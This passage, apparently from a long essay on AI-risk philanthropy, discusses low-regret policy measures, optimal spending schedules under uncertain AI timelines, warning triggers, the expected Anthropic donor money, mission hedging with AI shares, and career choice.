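| Long-term research grant | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

All three forecasters agree that the reporting project is useful, but all three would rather fund the research. The funder should therefore compare low-regret measures with its other options instead of approving them automatically. As spending on research rises, each additional $10 million will do less good. Once it does only half as much good as it does now, its expected value under the pooled forecast will be about 2.7 units, and the reporting project will be the better choice.

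Winter and Bullock largely dismiss this problem for governments. They think the stakes justify devoting almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation, even to a measure that is 95 per cent likely to be a waste. But that argument would justify nearly every measure on a long list, so a government cannot use it to decide which to take first. Even with more money, a government would not immediately have more people who can evaluate advanced AI.

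Political effort is limited too. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became federal law in the United States in 2023. A weak AI law might use up the best opportunity for years, or pass only as part of a deal that stops states from making stronger laws. They still argue that people who want stricter rules should support preparation while they continue to campaign, because proposals such as an international ban have no realistic chance in the near future. Their argument is convincing while Congress is unwilling to act, but less so after a serious incident, when stronger laws might become possible.

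The low-regret label can also cover measures that many people would oppose. The list from Fist and colleagues includes tighter controls on chip exports to China. They think their full set of recommended measures could extend America's lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years, giving it more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. Someone who thinks safety depends on cooperation with China, or who thinks, like Ord, that export controls may strengthen China's chip industry, could reasonably fear the opposite effect. The controls may still be good policy, but they are hard to call low-regret because they could harm another person's plan.

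Critics also worry that a government with more power to regulate AI will use that power too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They prefer measures that help officials understand AI without giving them much new control over companies, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. But a contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that if civilian agencies can't handle an AI crisis, the government may turn to the military, the intelligence services or heavy-handed restrictions.

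### Whether these measures are enough in Early

The measures that everyone accepts may be too weak for an emergency. An audit can reveal that a company is training a dangerous system, but someone still needs the authority to stop the training. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation will not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are already appearing.

Some measures will also take too long. Fist and colleagues recommend a three-year national programme to find and fix flaws in critical software. If it started in January 2027, it would finish just as the invented Early scenario ends. They also want Congress to expand the electricity supply for AI, but new transmission lines take an average of about ten years to plan, approve and build. By contrast, companies could start reporting incidents as soon as a law took effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in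 July 2026, would give them 72 hours to report a critical incident.

Supporters can reply that weak measures make stronger ones possible. For example, two countries that distrust each other are unlikely to limit dangerous AI research unless each can check what the other is doing. Fist and colleagues want to develop technology that would let countries do this without revealing commercial secrets. They fear that without it, the only way to slow the riskiest work may be to pause everything. By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology.

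This reply is stronger for Middle than for Early, because half-finished technology may be useless in 2028. The invented board could pay for quick measures such as help with incident reporting, but a member who believes A should still ask for money for projects aimed at Early. If the board funds only what every member supports, it will avoid an argument about dates but may have nothing strong enough to help if A is right.

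## How fast to spend and what to keep in reserve

After the invented board has chosen its projects, it must decide how much of the $100 million to spend in 2027. Spending now can help if transformative AI arrives early, and it can build organisations that stay useful for years. If the board keeps some money in reserve, that money earns a return and the board can direct it later with better information.

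Supporters of patient philanthropy would keep most of the money, invest it for decades and then give away much more. At a 5 per cent annual return, $100 million grows to $432 million in thirty years. But transformative AI might arrive before the money is spent, when it is too late to prepare. A 5 per cent return makes up for about a 4.8 per cent risk of this each year. Dividing each invented forecaster's probability of Early equally among its three years gives an annual risk of 1.7 per cent for C, 6.7 per cent for B and 16.7 per cent for A. Judged by the return alone, the funder should wait only if it believes C.

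### What better information is worth

Waiting can still do more good if the funder learns enough in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funder can spend its money now or wait two years. A dollar does 1 unit of good if spent on the scenario that happens and 0.4 units if spent on another. The staff's best guess is right 60 per cent of the time, and in two years they expect a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The reserve earns 5 per cent a year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives before the two years are up and makes it worthless.

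Spending now yields

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 units per dollar.

Waiting yields

(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) × 1.05² × 0.9 = 0.87 units per dollar.

The funder should therefore wait. If the later signal were no better than the present guess, waiting would yield only 0.75 units per dollar, slightly less than spending now. The better signal adds 0.12 units per dollar, which is the option value of waiting. Spending now becomes the better choice once the chance that AI arrives first exceeds about 22 per cent.

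| Invented forecast | Chance that AI arrives within two years | Value of waiting, per dollar | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0.65 | Spend now |
| B | 13% | 0.84 | Wait |
| C | 3% | 0.94 | Wait |
| Pooled | 17% | 0.81 | Wait |

The case for waiting is weaker than it appears from the last row. With a 17 per cent chance of early arrival, waiting is justified only if the later signal is right at least 71 per cent of the time. Another two years of evidence may not narrow the range of dates, so the staff should ask exactly what they expect to learn by 2029.

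But the calculation assumes that money is useless once AI has arrived. If a dollar could still do 0.34 units of good then, waiting would be as good as spending now, even for someone who believes A. The example also assumes constant returns. If returns diminish, the funder can pay for its best projects now and save the money that would otherwise go to its weakest ones.

### A model of the whole spending schedule

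A funder doesn't have to choose a single date. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how much to spend each year when nobody knows the deadline. They imagine one funder that controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk, which they estimate at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and saves the rest.

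Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is how much control people have over how AI develops, whether through personal connections or laws. Doubling a year's spending on research produces about 23 per cent more new research, while doubling spending on influence increases that year's growth in influence by 15 per cent. Research goes out of date at 3 per cent a year, but half of any influence is lost in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Cook guesses that a dollar bought about 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2 per cent as much.

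The model combines the two stocks into a single measure of preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives in year *t*, the chance of success is

*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra work helps most near *S*₀. The funder then tries to make the following total as large as possible:

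sum over all years of *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × exp(−*d* × *t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives in year *t*. The discount rate *d*, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer solve this with optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time. For each date, the method calculates how much one more unit of money, research or influence would add to the total. Along the best path, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. The rule that last dollars should be equally valuable therefore applies across years as well as across scenarios.

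The next table gives the recommended yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of remaining capital, and how much better the best schedule does than spending 4 per cent every year. "Easy" means that success would have been 25 per cent likely if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" 10 per cent and "hard" 4 per cent. Some cells have a range because the paper gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
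|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year; 38% better | 18% a year; 18% better | 15% a year; 12% better |
| Medium | 30% a year; 39% better | 12% a year; 15% better | 10% a year; 12% better |
| Hard | 35% a year; 12% better | 6–8% a year; 6% better | 5–9% a year; 2% better |

Shorter AGI timelines raise the best spending rate in nearly every case, but the effect of the problem's difficulty depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is probably less than a decade away, savings have little time to grow, so a funder does better to spend faster when the problem is hard. If AGI is decades away, a funder facing a hard problem does better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most.

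The gains are relative, so a schedule that is 39 per cent better would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to about 28 per cent. The best schedule is usually 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the interest. When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the choice of schedule hardly matters.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the idea of saving for long timelines because little can be done in short ones. In their model, this is seldom the best strategy for a funder who expects AGI soon, and even a funder whose median forecast for AGI is 2050 should spend quickly now if research cannot replace influence and influence is about to become much more expensive.

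All these results depend on about 40 inputs, some of which Cook had thought about for as little as five minutes. A simulation added to the paper later drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges and compared simple spending schedules across the draws. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. The best schedule with one change of pace spent about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and about 6 per cent afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but its lower rates are a reason not to use the table's 30 per cent without agreeing with the assumptions behind it.

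### Why an earlier model recommended slower spending

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which describes an earlier model, recommends spending at most 5 per cent a year. If the median date for AGI is ten years away, the funder should spend 5 per cent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. If the median is about 2050, spending should peak at 3 per cent. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

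The difference comes mainly from how each model values leftover money. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so money unspent when AGI arrives is wasted unless the funder can spend it at the last minute. The earlier model assumes that if AGI is friendly, the funder can still do good with what remains, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. The logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so the model never recommends spending everything. An earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, recommended spending a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions all of it.

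The earlier model also leaves out the possibility that influence will fade or become more expensive, which removes one reason to spend early. It sets spending only once a decade and assumes that money turns into research instantly, so a funder that has saved for thirty years can buy all the research it wants in the thirty-first. This makes delay look safer than it is. A funder that wants to use either model should first decide what to assume its money could do after transformative AI arrives, because that assumption affects the answer more than the choice of mathematics does.

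### What has changed since 2022

When Cook and Corlouer chose their inputs, Metaculus users' median date for AGI was 2040, compared with about 2033 in early 2026. The columns are also better read as years away than as calendar dates. The 2030 column described a median eight years away, which would now be 2034. The invented funder's pooled median of 2038 is about twelve years away, between the first two columns. For a problem of medium difficulty, that suggests a rate between 12 and 30 per cent.

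| Share of remaining capital spent each year | Invented funder's spending by the end of 2029 | Left at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 million | $99 million |
| 12% | $33 million | $79 million |
| 30% | $68 million | $40 million |

The financial inputs are even older. Cook and Corlouer counted roughly $32 billion in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do most good. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the paper's publication. They assumed that the movement's money was growing at 20 per cent a year, based on an increase from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same figures give about 6 per cent. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, though they still found that funders should spend faster than the 1 to 3 per cent a year typical at the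 time.

The model also leaves out research by anyone the funder doesn't pay, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It assumes that influence cannot delay AGI and that returns diminish at the same rate every year.

Its advice is for all funders together, so a single funder has to adjust it. If the whole field should spend 12 per cent a year but spends only 3, a funder with a small share of the money can spend its entire budget at once and the total will still be well below 12 per cent. If the rest of the field is already spending too fast, the same funder should hold its money back.

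### Idle money and the capacity to act

A funder can keep its options open without leaving all its money in an investment account. It can build relationships with companies and officials, support institutions that could expand, write plans in advance, and hire staff who know how to assess grants. These cost money now but make money spent later more useful.

Ord set out the case for such work in 2014, when he expected most of the risk to be decades away. Unlike specific research, general resources such as skills, money and political influence can serve whichever problem turns out to matter. Correcting a field's direction also does more good the earlier it happens. Because growth compounds, Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that growing too fast could dilute the movement's values or make it collapse. Some research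 also has to begin early because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

One reader replied that people join a movement because of its research, so a field that only recruits may attract people who mostly like talking about research. In January 2026, when the essay reappeared on a discussion forum, another reader wrote that the field should have put more into growth and less into research over the previous decade.

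Cook and Corlouer's second model gives a similar answer, with specific yearly rates. The funder has a stock of capacity, including people, skills and trust, which grows if left alone. It can "crunch", using up capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The best rate of crunching in the model is no more than about 3 per cent of capacity a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent if it is 2030. These results assume very little chance of AGI in the first few years, and Cook and Corlouer say that a higher chance would raise the starting rate, so someone who believes A should give them little weight.

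Capacity is especially valuable if a clear warning comes shortly before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, six months' warning in which the funder can spend 10 per cent of its money makes the discounted chance of success 36 per cent higher than with no warning. A year's warning with 20 per cent of the money makes it 56 per cent higher. The possibility of a late warning also raises the recommended spending beforehand, probably in part because existing research and influence make last-minute work more productive.

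The other 80 or 90 per cent of the money may be impossible to use. Some of it will be in assets the funder can't sell quickly, and staff may not be sure the warning is real. The most useful research may have to happen inside one company's secure buildings, and companies may distrust outsiders. People who think AGI is months away may not care much about a salary. Cook guessed that doubling the money in this period would produce only about 4 per cent more research.

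Suppose the invented funder has $40 million in reserve and could spend 10 per cent of it, or $4 million, during a six-month warning. If it pays $5 million now for a grantmaking team and agreements with several institutions, it might be able to spend 60 per cent of the remaining $35 million in the same period, which is $21 million, or about five times as much.

Real funders have faced the same shortage. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled its staff in a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Its staff said the grants were about as good as before. Capacity still has to be maintained, because staff leave and a relationship with one company is of little use if another takes the lead.

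### Signposts, triggers and how they fail

A reserve is useful only if the funder eventually spends it. An adaptive plan sets out first steps, signposts, triggers and a prepared response to each trigger. A signpost is something observable that helps show which scenario is coming, such as the length of the research projects AI can complete alone. A trigger is the level a signpost must reach for the funder to change its plan. An if-then commitment is a promise to carry out the prepared response when that happens.

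The invented funder could base its trigger on the earlier calculation and commit to releasing $20 million for Early projects within sixty days if its pooled chance of transformative AI within two years passes 22 per cent. The pooled chance is now about 17 per cent. It would pass 22 per cent, even with every forecast unchanged, if the staff raised A's weight from a third to more than about 53 per cent.

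Even a good trigger will produce many false alarms. Suppose transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years, and the trigger sounds an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where AI arrives and 20 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 cases, 80 alarms will be correct and 180 false, so an alarm means a 31 per cent chance that AI will arrive within two years. That is above the 22 per cent threshold, so the funder should act even though more than two thirds of alarms are false. Its board should know this beforehand, or it may ignore the second alarm because the first was wrong.

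A trigger that fires too late is a more serious problem. If a project takes eighteen months to set up, its trigger has to fire at least eighteen months before the project must be ready. If the only reliable signs appear six months ahead, the funder must start the project without waiting for them and use triggers only for things it can do quickly.

Triggers can also fail because nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. "When AGI exists" would be useless as a trigger, since about a fifth of the researchers in the October survey think AGI already exists. A measure of progress inside the leading companies would be more informative, but companies can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted part of METR's analysis. So the funder should specify who will judge each trigger and what will happen if the data stop coming. Many funders may also watch the same indicators. If they all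 release money in the same month, they will compete for the same few experts, which is a reason to sign some agreements early.

Finally, the board may refuse to act. Members who opposed the plan can call the evidence unclear, and members who supported it may have left. The funder can make refusal harder by giving an independent body control of the money, with fixed instructions, but then the funder can't correct a badly chosen trigger. A compromise is to hand over only part of the reserve. The plan also needs to cover the case where the trigger is never met, for example by setting a date after which the money goes to Late work.

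### Giving before the money from Anthropic arrives

A funder that waits will also be giving alongside different donors. The blogger jefftk argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that donations made soon would probably do much more good than later ones, because many of Anthropic's staff share his outlook on charity and might soon be rich. If other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 increases its budget by 10 per cent this year but by only 1 per cent next year. He usually gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

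Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into its own fund. Its employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company will match with about $53 billion more. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

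None of this money will reach charities quickly. Most employees may have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and the founders up to a year. Donors can then leave money indefinitely in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no yearly minimum for grants. Anthropic has not said when its own fund will start giving. The amount is also uncertain. A fall in the share price cut the estimated value of the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match from $156 billion to $144 billion within four days. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* suggests about $400 billion in charitable assets for Anthropic and OpenAI together and considers spending 10 per cent a year plausible, but warns that the range of outcomes is very wide.

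MacAskill reaches the opposite conclusion to jefftk. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast, he argues that large donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. He thinks investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. Donors could also hire AI systems instead of scarce experts, and act faster than large institutions while prices are changing. He accepts that his case is much weaker for small donors, and that donors' values may drift while they wait. He also worries that giving well may require years of practical experience that AI labour can't speed up.

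*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) recommends that a large donor give away 30 to 50 per cent of its budget before the end of 2029. It reports MacAskill's draft estimate that such a donor might give away 5 per cent. It argues that future donors who expect rapid AI progress already own AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as anything saved now. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of all the funding in a field. If the donor instead invests that money and it grows tenfold, while the rest of the field's funding grows to $1 trillion a year, the donor will provide only about 1 per cent. New organisations also need time to find out what works and earn people's trust.

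The two positions overlap more than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities now, and thinks the best spending will often be the kind that prepares donors to give more later. Carol N replies that most ordinary grants already do this, because they create the organisations that can use more money later.

The blogger thezvi objects more strongly to MacAskill's plan. He thinks money would be far less useful after an intelligence explosion, because humanity would either have lost control or have plenty of funding. In the comments on her post, Carol N traces this dispute to MacAskill's view that futures without a catastrophe vary enormously in value. On that view, a donor could still do much good after the most dangerous period has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has less reason to save.

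The invented example of waiting two years gives a rough test of whether to wait before funding a particular cause. Waiting yielded 0.87 units per dollar and spending now 0.76, so waiting loses its advantage if new donors lower the value of a dollar by 13 per cent. With logarithmic returns, this happens once total spending on the cause rises by about 15 per cent. If the new donors fund AI safety research at anything like the expected scale, spending will rise by much more than that, and the funder should pay for that research now.

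The money expected from Anthropic donors is no reason to give sooner to causes those donors are likely to avoid. For example, a commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* doubted that the share sale would help PauseAI, which campaigns against the kind of development Anthropic does.

Some charities are already preparing for larger donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Recipients need mobile phones, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for them. The phones will be useful even if the donations are smaller than expected. An AI safety group that doubles its staff in the hope of larger donations takes a bigger risk, because it may have to lay people off if the share price falls or the founders change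 their minds. The invented funder could keep enough in reserve to cover a year of salaries at the groups it encourages to expand.

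## Investing the endowment as a hedge

The invented funder has to invest whatever it keeps in reserve. The earlier calculations assumed a return of 5 per cent a year in every scenario, but some assets would do much better in one scenario than in another. Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value in the scenarios where money will do the most good. A donor who thinks money will do the most good if AI comes early would usually buy shares in AI companies and chip makers.

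Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed the strategy for foundations that fight a harmful activity. In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the amount of harm and the value of the foundation's shares. The foundation then spends the endowment on reducing the harm. If the harm and a company's profits rise together, holding the company's shares gives the foundation more money when there is more harm to reduce. A charity that fights lung cancer might therefore hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would.

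Investing the endowment as a hedge helps only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. An anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit meets this condition, because the same campaign helps more people when more people smoke. The foundation also needs a specific aim. According to an American Economic Association article on Roth Tran's work, hedging climate change with oil shares would not suit most universities, because their missions are too broad.

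### When the hedge beats a diversified fund

Suppose the hypothetical funder will spend its reserve in two years, and AI progress over that time has a 25 per cent chance of being fast and a 75 per cent chance of being slow. A dollar in a diversified fund grows to $1.20 in both cases. A dollar in AI shares grows to $2.00 if progress is fast and shrinks to $0.80 if it is slow, so its expected value is $1.10.

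If AI shares boom exactly when progress is fast, the two have a correlation of 1, which is a perfect link. In a second version, the shares boom 40 per cent of the time when progress is fast and 20 per cent of the time when it is slow. The correlation is then 0.2, where 0 would mean no link.

| Invented investment of $1 | Average value if progress is fast | Average value if slow | Expected good if money is equally useful | If 3 times as useful when fast | If 10 times as useful when fast |
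|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund | $1.20 | $1.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 3.90 |
| AI shares, perfect link | $2.00 | $0.80 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 5.60 |
| AI shares, weak link | $1.28 | $1.04 | 1.10 | 1.74 | 3.98 |

With the perfect link, AI shares are the better choice if money is more than 1.5 times as useful when progress is fast. With the weak link, the threshold is six times.

*When to diversify?* (2022) turns this into a formula. It defines an asset's mission-correlated return as

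correlation × volatility of the asset's return × volatility of money's usefulness,

where volatility measures how widely something varies, and usefulness is measured relative to its average. The donor can add the result to the asset's ordinary expected return. When money is three times as useful in the fast case, the formula gives AI shares an extra 30 percentage points with the perfect link and 6 with the weak one. The diversified fund's ordinary return is 10 points higher, so only the perfect link makes up the difference.

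### Estimates for real portfolios

Michael Dickens tried to estimate these quantities for AI in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). He asked whether a donor should put the next dollar into AI shares or into a diversified portfolio, which the donor could enlarge by borrowing. In his main model, the usefulness of money rises in proportion to AI progress.

Nobody can measure the volatility of AI progress directly, so Dickens used substitutes. The revenue of American industries varied by 18 to 20 per cent a year, AI benchmark scores by about 15 per cent, and a measure based on Metaculus forecasts by 4 to 9 per cent. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with benchmark progress, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He concluded that a simple hedge portfolio would have a correlation with AI progress of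 0.3 at best, and guessed that even a carefully built one would probably not exceed 0.5.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation AI shares need to beat the global market portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

The hedge did worse against a portfolio that favours cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. Dickens expected this portfolio to earn more than the market, and the hedge fell short of it even under optimistic assumptions. Overall, the hedge was usually worse than a diversified portfolio with borrowing. Dickens gave a 70 per cent chance that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into mission hedging.

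The result depends heavily on cheap borrowing. Dickens assumed that AI shares would return 7 per cent a year and the global portfolio 5 per cent, with much less volatility. A donor who borrowed at his assumed rate of 2 per cent could invest 2.8 times their money in the global portfolio, take the same risk as with AI shares, and expect to earn about 10 per cent a year. If borrowing cost 4 per cent, the expected return would fall to just under 7 per cent and the advantage would disappear, unless the portfolio's return had risen too. Dickens thought that donors who cannot borrow should probably hedge.

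A quick spreadsheet model, posted in an online discussion, gave a more favourable result. It assumed that AI companies would return 20 per cent a year for ten years if timelines were short and less than the global market if they were long. It also assumed money would be ten times as useful if timelines were short. Under these assumptions, the hedge was worth as much as an extra 2 per cent a year. In an extended version, the best share of AI companies in the portfolio was about 8 per cent, though the person who built it called the inputs fairly arbitrary.

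A critic replied that the spreadsheet ignored how volatility reduces compound returns. An investment that gains 30 per cent and then loses 30 per cent ends up 9 per cent down, while one that gains and then loses 15 per cent ends up about 2 per cent down. Adjusting for this turned the hedge's benefit of 2 per cent a year into a loss of 1.1 per cent. But if money were 100 times as useful with short timelines, rather than ten times, the hedge would be worth an extra 24 per cent a year even after the adjustment.

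The spreadsheet and Dickens's model give different results mainly because the spreadsheet assumes a perfect link and a tenfold difference in usefulness. Dickens assumes a weak link, and his measures of AI progress imply that usefulness changes by at most about 20 per cent in a typical year. The weak link seems more realistic, although his data end in 2021 at the latest, when AI was a much smaller part of most technology companies' business.

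The difference in usefulness is harder to judge. Cotton-Barratt's two models from 2015 imply that, leaving probabilities aside, extra work is 15 times or 3 times as useful if AI comes soon. But suppose the invented funder accepts Taylor's estimates of the future's value and can reduce takeover risk only half as much in Early as in the other scenarios. A dollar is then 0.55 times as useful in Early as on average in Middle and Late, so holding AI shares as a hedge for Early would be a mistake. Someone who thinks survival is possible only if AI comes late might prefer assets that rise when AI shares fall.

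Even a successful hedge can pay out too late. AI shares have to rise early enough for the donor to sell them and spend the money before the critical period ends. If AI improved suddenly inside one company, the donor might have only a few weeks to spend the gains before money stopped being useful.

### Whether markets already price in early AI

AI shares may also be expensive because other investors want the same protection. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' dividends, meanwhile, grow faster than the economy, so households bid up the price of AI shares as insurance. If the chance of a breakthrough is 1 per cent each year, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.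 The risk of extinction reduces this premium, because the insurance is useless if nobody survives.

A philanthropist who buys the same insurance pays the same premium and so should expect a lower return, which would be one reason AI shares return less on average in the invented example. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen warns that one of its propositions is wrong as written. The paper shows how a premium could arise, but doesn't establish how much of today's prices the premium explains.

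A donor could also hedge by betting against long-term bonds. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either enormous growth or extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) calculates that interest rates would settle at about 35 per cent if transformative AI arrived and the economy then grew by 30 per cent a year. Rising interest rates lower the price of existing bonds, so the donor would profit if markets began to expect transformative AI soon.

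The evidence so far gives that strategy little support. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined US government bonds around the release of 47 AI models from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect on yields.

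The bond market's response did not differ meaningfully whether Metaculus users had moved their AGI date earlier or later, and this finding matters more for anyone hedging a timeline. Björkegren cautions that the sample is small and that the release dates may coincide with other news. Still, a donor who had bet against bonds could not have counted on making money each time the forecast date moved earlier.

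### Donors who already own AI companies

Many AI safety donors already own too much of the AI industry. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, pointed out that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, still appeared to hold shares in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Nvidia's shares had fallen by at least half in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and in 2024 option prices implied about a 15 per cent chance of another such fall within a year. Anthropic's share sale has since made charities' prospects depend even more on the price of AI shares.

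Other donors' holdings affect how useful an extra dollar will be. In the invented example with the perfect link, money is three times as useful when AI progress is fast. But if every other donor in the field holds only AI shares, the field has 2.5 times as much money after a boom as after a slump. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is then only 1.2 times as useful in the fast case. That is below the threshold of 1.5, so the funder should choose the diversified fund even though the hedge works perfectly.

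The formula in *When to diversify?* suggests that the harm from buying shares the field already holds can be much larger than the benefit of hedging. Suppose 30 per cent of a field's money is in one company whose shares have a volatility of 60 per cent, as Nvidia's did in 2024. When the shares fall by 10 per cent, the field loses 3 per cent of its money, and an extra dollar becomes about 3 per cent more useful. Buying more of them therefore has a mission-correlated return of about −1 × 60% × 18%, or −11 per cent a year, where the 18% is 30 per cent of the shares' volatility. If the shares also had a correlation of 0.3 with AI progress, and that progress made the usefulness of money vary by 14 per cent a year, hedging would add back only about 2.5 percentage points.

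For this reason, *When to diversify?* advises most donors to hold assets that other donors in their field do not. It makes an exception for someone who gives only to reduce AI risk, and suggests such a donor could plausibly keep 20 per cent of their portfolio in AI shares.

How harmful a crash would be depends on its cause. If AI progress has slowed, the donor loses money when the need is less urgent, which a mission hedger accepts in advance. But there would still be work to do to prepare for AI arriving later, and organisations that closed during the slump would be hard to rebuild. If the cause is a recession, donors lose money although the risk from AI may be as great as before. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises a worse possibility, that AI shares will collapse because AI development is going badly, when donations are needed most. It acknowledges that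 a fall could instead most likely mean AI was less powerful than investors had expected, but considers this inconsistent with the technical evidence.

Selling all AI shares is also risky. Todd argues that if transformative AI begins to arrive, AI companies could grow from 5 per cent of a share index to more than half of it. Their shares would then do about ten times as well as the index, and a donor who owned none would miss almost all of the gain.

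A partial sale limits both risks. Suppose a donor with $100 million in AI shares sells $80 million of them and puts the proceeds into assets that keep their value.

| Invented donor's portfolio | If AI shares halve | If AI shares rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the AI shares | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Sells 80 per cent | $90 million | $280 million |
| Sells everything | $100 million | $100 million |

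Founders and employees often cannot sell their shares immediately. Until then, if their company allows it, they could buy put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Participants in one online discussion suggested investing in land, electricity producers and mining companies, which might do well during an AI boom without following AI shares from month to month. But most of these investments would probably also lose value in a recession.

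### Objections to profiting from AI companies

Colbourn, the PauseAI supporter who bet on AI catastrophe, objected in the comments on Todd's article that AI safety donors who own AI shares are like climate donors who own oil companies. His main concern was the conflict of interest, since a donor waiting for shares to rise tenfold has a reason to believe in longer timelines and to oppose a pause.

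One reader suggested holding the shares in a foundation or donor-advised fund, so that the donor could not profit personally. Colbourn answered that the bias would remain, because almost any donor would like to be able to give away a billion dollars. He did not object to broad index funds, although the reader pointed out that about 30 per cent of the S&P 500 was already in seven large technology companies. Todd also worried that AI shares could bias safety advocates and make them less credible. He doubted that this harm outweighed having ten times as much money if transformative AI arrived, but remained uneasy about it.

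Another objection is that investing in AI companies helps them grow. This effect is probably small for large public companies, since most buyers get their shares from other investors. *When to diversify?* estimates that an extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and by less for the largest companies. The objection is stronger for start-ups, which receive investors' money directly.

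Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind, has defended such investments. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and to steer AI towards safety, but thought this plan had failed. He has since given a reason closer to mission hedging. He says he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations are more needed if AI progresses quickly. He also argues that Anthropic would have raised the money without him.

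Critics replied that a well-known safety donor who invests in an AI company appears to endorse it, and may later find it harder to criticise the company publicly. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback and said it had made him hesitate. A donor who only wants a hedge can avoid much of this problem by buying shares in listed companies, where the purchase is less visible and gives the company little new money. The hypothetical funder could also publish its holdings and let people who own no AI shares decide on grants to campaigns for a pause.

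## Choosing a career or training path under disputed timelines

Someone who wants to spend their working life preparing for transformative AI faces the same rival forecasts as the invented funder, but can't hedge in the same way. The funder can put 25 per cent of its money into Early, 30 into Middle and 45 into Late. A person who divided each week like that between emergency planning, a doctorate and a political career would probably fail at all of them. Unfinished training may also be of little use, since half a medical degree doesn't qualify anyone to practise medicine. When forecasts shift, a funder can redirect its uncommitted money within weeks, but a chemist may need years to become a diplomat.

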